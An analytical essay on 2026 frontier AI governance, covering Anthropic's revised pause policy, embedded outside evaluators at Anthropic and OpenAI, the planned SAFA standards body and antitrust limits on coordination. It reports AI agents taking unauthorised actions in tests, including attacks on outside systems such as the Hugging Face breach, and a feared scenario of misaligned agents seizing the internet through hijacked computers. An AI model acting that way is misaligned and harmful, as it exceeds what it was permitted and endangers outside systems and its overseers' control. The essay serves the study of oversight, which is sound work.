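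Anthropic's new policy centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. In 2023 the company had offered to stop before its rivals did. Now, unless it is well ahead, it offers only to match their safety once it has strong evidence that they are all careful. This resembles the Tit for Tat strategy without its cooperative first move.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the first game between the invented companies Alder and Birch, a company that complied alone got nothing. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge knowing that rivals might not follow. Anthropic changed its terms when keeping them looked likely to hurt it, which is when rivals most need to be able to rely on a promise.

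*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. "Broken" may be too strong for a policy that always allowed revision. But by May 2026 Anthropic had listed three more versions after 3.0, and a rival can hardly plan around a promise that changes every few weeks.

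*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, describes four versions of a scheme for pausing jointly. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions. They could also hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests. Under the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause. Developers would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the versions where everyone stops, a company that pauses does not fall behind its rivals, which removes the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause.

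### A change of setting in summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests, including attacks on outside systems. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face drew the most attention, but Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

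The incidents also exposed a weakness in how outsiders tested models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. When OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already on sale. To judge whether a rival was careful, a company now needed to know how the rival trained its models and used them internally. No developer would give a competitor that information, but one might show it to an independent evaluator.

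Employees put pressure on their companies too. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* discusses "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter signed by 1,224 employees of frontier developers. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. They asked for the ability to control the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Because developers compete hard for researchers, they probably gave these signatures more weight than they would have given the same number from the public.

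### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI was advancing much faster than before, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

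He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two, he believed. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose halting training.

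His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

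A company can take only the first of these steps alone, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. That step also makes the next one easier, because a limit on progress does little good if nobody can check it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work on laws, and that permanent evaluators would improve the process.

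### How the rivals answered

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He was the only rival chief executive to make a similar concession in response.

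Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during the companies' own tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Neither man offered anything in return. Both could agree without giving anything up, and their companies would have gained if Anthropic had slowed down while they carried on.

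Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Because a delay can reduce a company's sales, Zuckerberg gave more evidence of restraint than Musk did when he agreed.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed the call. Their opposition mattered most for joint limits on progress, which Amodei thought would need government support, whereas either company could admit evaluators without anyone's permission.

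### Bargaining over the evaluators' terms

The two companies then had to decide what outsiders could see and publish. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

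Both companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, also gave developers time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it gives the company some influence over when bad news appears.

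Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic created two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

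Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies. Faculty, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, fits this rule less well. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Critics compare the arrangement to accounting, where firms have had conflicts of interest over the clients they audit.

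OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) set out Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed made public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six, with ongoing access promised | Six, for four months |
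| Access | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. Substantive talks with others must go through OpenAI |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
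| Public complaint about limits | Yes, without revealing the hidden information | Yes, including how the redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo must find records that show this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

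Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz, this looks more like contract work than an independent check.

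Several researchers said these measures fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI's terms for METR were narrower than METR had proposed. Those terms are still better than the ones for the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, which gave outside researchers six days on site.

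OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's reply to Amodei. If OpenAI acted because of its agreement with the government, Anthropic can learn less from the assessments about how OpenAI will respond to Anthropic's next concession. California had also just sued OpenAI over its safety record, which gave the company another possible motive. OpenAI may have had several motives at once, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered.

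### The first unwelcome findings

As of the end of November, neither company's embedded evaluators appear to have published a report, and no third developer appears to have announced a comparable programme. Apollo's four months run until about mid-March 2027. But METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, which give an early indication of how outside review may work. They came from an investigation that began before Amodei's essay and, as an Anthropic co-founder explained, was separate from the embedded programme.

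METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

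METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, but it means rivals have to take METR's word about Anthropic's pace, because the evidence that would let them judge it for themselves would also help them match it.

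### Does a slowdown protect the leader?

Some critics read Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's planned sale of shares. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Such critics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

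Suppose Alder is four months ahead of Birch and both improve at the same rate. Birch will reach Alder's present level in four months. If both companies agree to improve half as fast, Birch will need eight months, so Alder can sell the stronger model for twice as long. If they instead agree to a ceiling on capability at Alder's present level, Birch will catch up in four months and Alder will lose its lead. The leader therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a speed limit to a ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation.

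Ojha replied to the same charge in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* when Amodei made a similar case in June. Amodei had argued for controls when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and he continued to do so as Anthropic caught up and took the lead. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The company later delayed training its next model.

This is a fair defence of his motives, but a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it. A rival could reasonably ask for a ceiling, or for a longer delay by the leader, as a condition of agreeing. The charge does not apply to embedded evaluators, because they do not slow any company down.

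### How costly the two moves were

The pause pledge and the embedded evaluators differ on each of the features that make a costly signal convincing.

| | Pause pledge | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Price | High, but due only if safeguards fell behind | Lower, but immediate: staff time, exposure of secrets, unwelcome findings |
| Visibility | A public promise, though Anthropic judged when a pause was due | Outsiders see the evidence and can publish conclusions |
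| Ease of reversal | Anthropic could issue a new version of the policy | Anthropic could end the access, but could not take back what evaluators had published |
| Rival's gain from not answering | Time and customers while Anthropic paused | Secrecy, at some risk to its reputation |

Until a pause was required, a developer that never intended to stop could have made the 2023 pledge as easily as an honest one. The evaluators were a smaller burden than a long pause would have been, but Anthropic could not postpone all of it.

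How much a developer proves about its honesty by admitting evaluators depends on the terms of access. Suppose a developer that admits them gains 3 points in reputation and loses 1 point in staff time and leaked secrets. An honest developer gains 2 points overall. A developer hiding a serious failure would lose another 5 points if the evaluators found and published it, so it gains from admitting them only if the chance of this is below 40%. If evaluators have an 80% chance of finding the failure and a 90% chance of being able to publish it, the combined chance is 72%, and the dishonest developer will refuse. If limiting interviews to approved staff reduces the chance of finding the failure to 50%, and redactions reduce the chance of publishing it to 60%, the combined chance is 30%. The dishonest developer will then admit evaluators too, so their presence will no longer distinguish it from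 the honest one.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument over interviews and redactions was about more than convenience. They also suggest why OpenAI might prefer narrower terms even if it has nothing to hide, since it would gain much of the same reputation while exposing less. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect.

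Rivals had less to gain by ignoring the evaluators than by ignoring the pause pledge, and Amodei believes they may also have something to lose. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works better for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field.

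Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that its signals are always accurate, because applicants may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that when a company races ahead to set an example, it gives its rivals a reason to race too. Pressure from recruits works only if enough of them care about outside evaluators. If most care more about pay or working on the strongest model, a developer can endorse outside evaluation, admit no evaluators and lose very little.

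## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can find out whether a company follows its own rules, but each developer still chooses its own tests and thresholds. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a national body that would test all frontier models the same way. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private version without government oversight. OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working together, but most details come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

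### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called on the United States to create a "Standards Body" for frontier AI. Companies would provide most of its money, which must be enough to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would decide which benchmark scores make a model "Frontier-class" and test such models for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and deception. Models below that level, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

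Suppose Alder, one of the two invented companies, trains a model that scores above the line. At first, Alder could choose whether to submit it for review. Once the tests had proved reliable, the model would have to pass them before Alder could offer it in the United States. The same rule could apply to foreign developers and to open-weight models. Hassabis wrote that companies would share their models "up to 30 days before release". Taken literally, this is a maximum, so Alder could submit its model two days before launch. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much firmer commitment.

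Developers would help design the early tests, so they could train their models to do well on them. Hassabis therefore wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, and to update its tests perhaps every quarter. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. But a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach that same month.

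Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Recent events helped his case. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners vetted by the government. These interventions made rejecting a common standard less attractive, because a company that did so could no longer assume it would be free to release its models when it liked.

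Rivals welcomed the proposal. Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Given the research on reactive devaluation, one would expect a cooler reception for a competitor's idea. The private briefings may have helped, and praising the proposal did not commit anyone to anything.

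The heads of the three companies still disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their proposals, each of which borrows from an existing regulator.

| | Model | Who could stop a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency, from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority | An industry-funded body under federal oversight, after a voluntary period |
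| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries, and can limit their access to frontier models and markets |

### How FINRA gets members, money and power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and checks that they follow them. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA licenses people who work in securities, watches the markets for manipulation, enforces its rules and settles disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency.

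Federal law requires almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and a firm that loses its membership generally loses the right to deal with the public. Firms can appeal to the SEC, which also has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

A voluntary body has much less power over its members than FINRA has over brokers. Suppose membership is worth 2 points a year to Alder in reputation and customer confidence. If the body fines Alder 3 points, Alder will leave instead of paying, so the body cannot enforce a fine above 2 points. For a broker, membership is worth nearly the whole business, so FINRA can impose very large fines before any firm would prefer to leave. Hassabis told Axios that frontier status would be a "prestige kind of asset". The prestige could well attract developers, but the body could not enforce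 a penalty larger than the prestige was worth to them.

Compulsory membership does not guarantee strict enforcement either. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low because some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm its new warning label for high-risk brokers in the label's first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records.

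These problems would probably be worse with three large members than with thousands of brokers, because a single company could provide a third of the budget. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs of the European code, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory. He also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

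### How the government dropped out

The administration seemed ready to act in July. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. No other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, which may explain why a securities regulator would supervise AI tests.

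In early August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. A developer that doesn't know the rules cannot prepare for them, so competitors who attended the meeting had an advantage.

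The plan for a joint public and private body then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. CNN's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Both explanations may be true, since a president's advisers are less likely to back an order that two powerful executives oppose.

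According to 李, who cites unnamed sources, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. The three had already begun talks before 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on slowing down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

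All three companies settled, for now, for less than their leaders had proposed. Amodei did not get an agency that could block a release, Hassabis did not get federal oversight, and Altman did not get an international forum. The companies gave these things up mainly because the White House would not provide them, so the outcome is little evidence of what any of them would concede to the other two. The White House's request also had an obvious weakness. The three companies already supported a standards body, so an agreement among them would not address the objections of the two executives who had opposed it.

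### What the authority would do

The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also work out how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

The work on existing promises could matter most. Under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. If Alder sets its threshold at five of twenty simulated networks and Birch sets its at eighteen, SAFA could propose a single number for both. Birch would then have to restrict models it can now sell freely, so it would probably argue for a high number. The companies have not reported agreeing on a number.

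People familiar with the plan described several other matters as unsettled in September.

| Question | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Will SAFA test models itself? | The working group is still discussing it |
| How will it divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)? | Undecided. Some members want to add tests to those CAISI already runs |
| Who can join? | Undecided |
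| Which models count as frontier? | SAFA would set the benchmarks. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round |
| How will it punish a member? | No details reported |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. Its director also resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that some people believed the center had lost influence in struggles within the administration. These problems are a reasonable argument for giving SAFA its own testers. But CAISI does not depend on the companies for its budget. If it kept its tests and SAFA only added to them, the public would still have one set of results that the developers had not paid for.

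The choice of leaders and advisers could also create conflicts of interest. The working group has considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. METR is now an assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes could end up advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. SAFA could exclude her from such decisions. The list is also tentative, and the group had not yet approached some of the people on it.

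How to define "frontier" may be the hardest question to settle. Hassabis wants to update the qualifying benchmarks as models improve. Suppose the authority begins by testing every model that can break into five of the twenty networks, then raises the threshold to twelve a year later because the best models now manage fifteen. An open-weight model that breaks into ten would escape review, though that is twice as many networks as the original threshold required. Hassabis warned in July that open models might have today's dangerous hacking abilities within 18 months. If the threshold kept rising, many of those models would be exempt. Keeping it at five would cover them, but the authority would then have to test far more developers, including small ones.

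Some people doubt that a new organisation is the answer. A person who had worked on matters involving the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding an institution. SAFA would differ from the Forum if it could test models and enforce its rules, but it is unclear from the reports whether it would have either power.

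### When an agreement between rivals is legal

Competition law limits what the three companies can agree to. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American law would treat different kinds of cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so it does not apply if Alder decides alone to delay its next model by six months. But if Alder delays because Birch has promised to do the same, the two companies have an agreement.

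Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal "per se", meaning they don't ask whether any good came of them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose Alder and Birch agree to run the same test on twenty networks and publish their scores. Each still decides what to build, when to sell it and at what price, and customers can compare the two models more easily. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case. Now suppose they agree that neither will release a new model before June. Customers lose both models until then, and neither company has to fear that the other will overtake it. A court could easily see this as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act. If the court treated it as illegal per se, the companies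 could not defend it by showing that they had acted to improve safety.

A full safety standard falls between these two cases because it also sets the result that triggers safeguards. If Alder and Birch agree that a model which breaks into five networks may be sold only to vetted customers, they have agreed to limit its sales. A court might well accept this as a reasonable safety rule, but the legal risk is greater than if they had agreed only on the test.

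Felstead applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing. But it also promised to start assisting the other project, which would presumably have to consent, and that consent could turn the decision into an unlawful agreement. He thinks the legality would depend on the details, and that most safety collaborations might survive in court. The uncertainty can still deter companies, and Felstead suggests it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

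Federal oversight might have reduced the companies' risk under competition law. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to fixed commission rates on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's supervision. An AI body created by executive order might not have had the same protection, but a purely private one has an even weaker claim to it. The White House asked the companies to agree first and promised to consider its own role later, which left them to negotiate when they had the least legal protection.

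### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI has said that no exemption is needed. The companies may have had different agreements in mind, which would partly explain the disagreement. OpenAI is probably right that developers can share common tests and incident reports without an exemption. But Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress, and a company's lawyers would want much more protection before agreeing to those.

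OpenAI's view is harder to apply to its own November proposal. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on capability that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or part of a word. A model that typically gives the correct continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit of 5 would allow the weaker model and forbid the stronger one.

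Altman wrote that he hoped developers could "agree as a field to common limits". Such an agreement would be much closer to the shared delay than to the shared test. OpenAI proposed a ceiling, which favours followers, while Amodei has proposed speed limits, which favour the leader, as the earlier example of a four-month lead showed. If Anthropic is ahead, each proposal favours the company that made it, though both could still be sincere.

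Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured narrow wording earlier in the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law. In October, companies were still asking Congress and federal regulators for protection, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Koenig describes their request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver attributed to Amodei. By calling the request "moat-digging", the administration implied that the companies wanted to protect their market from competitors.

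Felstead had proposed more limited remedies in March.

| Remedy | Who would act | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress | Pauses tied to a specific safety trigger, with time limits and review |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Congress | Exchanges of information about the risks of frontier models |
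| Restore and update the guidelines on collaboration between competitors | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Safety research, by signalling that the rule of reason applies |
| Review a proposal in advance | The Justice Department, at the companies' request | One specific arrangement |

The research act already requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, which competition law normally triples. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not cover a pause.

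Only the amendment to that act would clearly help with a slowdown, but Felstead admits that deadlock in Congress would make it hard to pass. New guidelines would be quicker. He saw some hope for them because Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing the old ones in 2024, though the administration's reaction in October suggests that this hope has faded. For SAFA's reported functions, an advance review by the Justice Department may be the most practical remedy. The companies could submit their planned rules on tests, incidents and auditors, and leave limits on development to Congress.

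Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies reasonably worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, and Felstead accepts that the AI industry already shows signs of concentration. He proposes making any exemption narrow, temporary and open to review. That would reduce the danger, but someone would still have to judge whether a pause was really about safety, and the companies currently hold most of the evidence.

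### Objections from companies outside the group

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but complained about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Cohere as a signatory of the Paris Call, which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. His company is evidently willing to accept some common rules when other parties help to write them.

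A rule can favour large companies even if the people who wrote it mean well. If each review cost a developer $10 million in staff time and computing power, that would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, but 5% for one with $200 million. Axios says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would have to build these up.

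Standards bodies have also excluded competitors on purpose. The steel-conduit maker Allied Tube and its allies packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a rival's plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that Allied Tube was not immune from competition law. This precedent offers some protection to a developer that SAFA treats unfairly, but a lawsuit can take years, and few small companies could wait that long for permission to sell a model.

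Open-weight developers have a more specific objection, which is that they cannot recall a published model, monitor its users or restrict it to vetted customers. If SAFA's tests assumed that every developer could do these things, an open-weight model could fail because of how its developer distributes it, even if it was no better at hacking than a closed model that passed. SAFA's founders might reply that a model is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. That is a serious argument, but accepting it would mean taking a side in the dispute over open weights. Meta and many others would probably be left out of the first round, when the founders write the rules, but could come under those rules later.

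Hassabis's proposal addressed some of these concerns. Models below the frontier would be exempt, open-source developers would have seats on the board, and he told Axios that independent members would form a majority. These are sensible protections, and the independent majority would matter most, because other members could always outvote a minority of open-source representatives. The reports about SAFA do not show that the three companies have kept any of these protections. If the companies want their rivals' trust, they could publish the draft rules and fill the open-source and independent seats before agreeing on the first threshold.

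Zuckerberg and Huang, whose objections went beyond the details, had both publicly questioned new regulation of AI. Huang called the predictions of catastrophe "irresponsible" and said they were not grounded in science. In his view, a body based on those predictions would slow useful products to prevent an imaginary danger. Huang has a strong commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, but his point about evidence still deserves a reply. Developers can want common tests without accepting forecasts of human extinction, because their models have already attacked outside systems. Independent tests would also help show which predictions were exaggerated.

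Zuckerberg's position looks more like an objection to control by rivals than indifference to risk. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and called for urgent work on safety. Meta and the three companies may therefore disagree less about the danger than about who should set the rules. A board on which Meta had a vote, or a standard set by government, might answer that objection better than more warnings about the danger.

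### California's answer

California chose the second option. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened in September, who advised the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. Random Lengths News reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Under Hassabis's plan, by contrast, the main review would come shortly before release. California could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. One of the experts, Gillian Hadfield, had worked with Askell and Brundage on the 2019 study of cooperation between AI developers.

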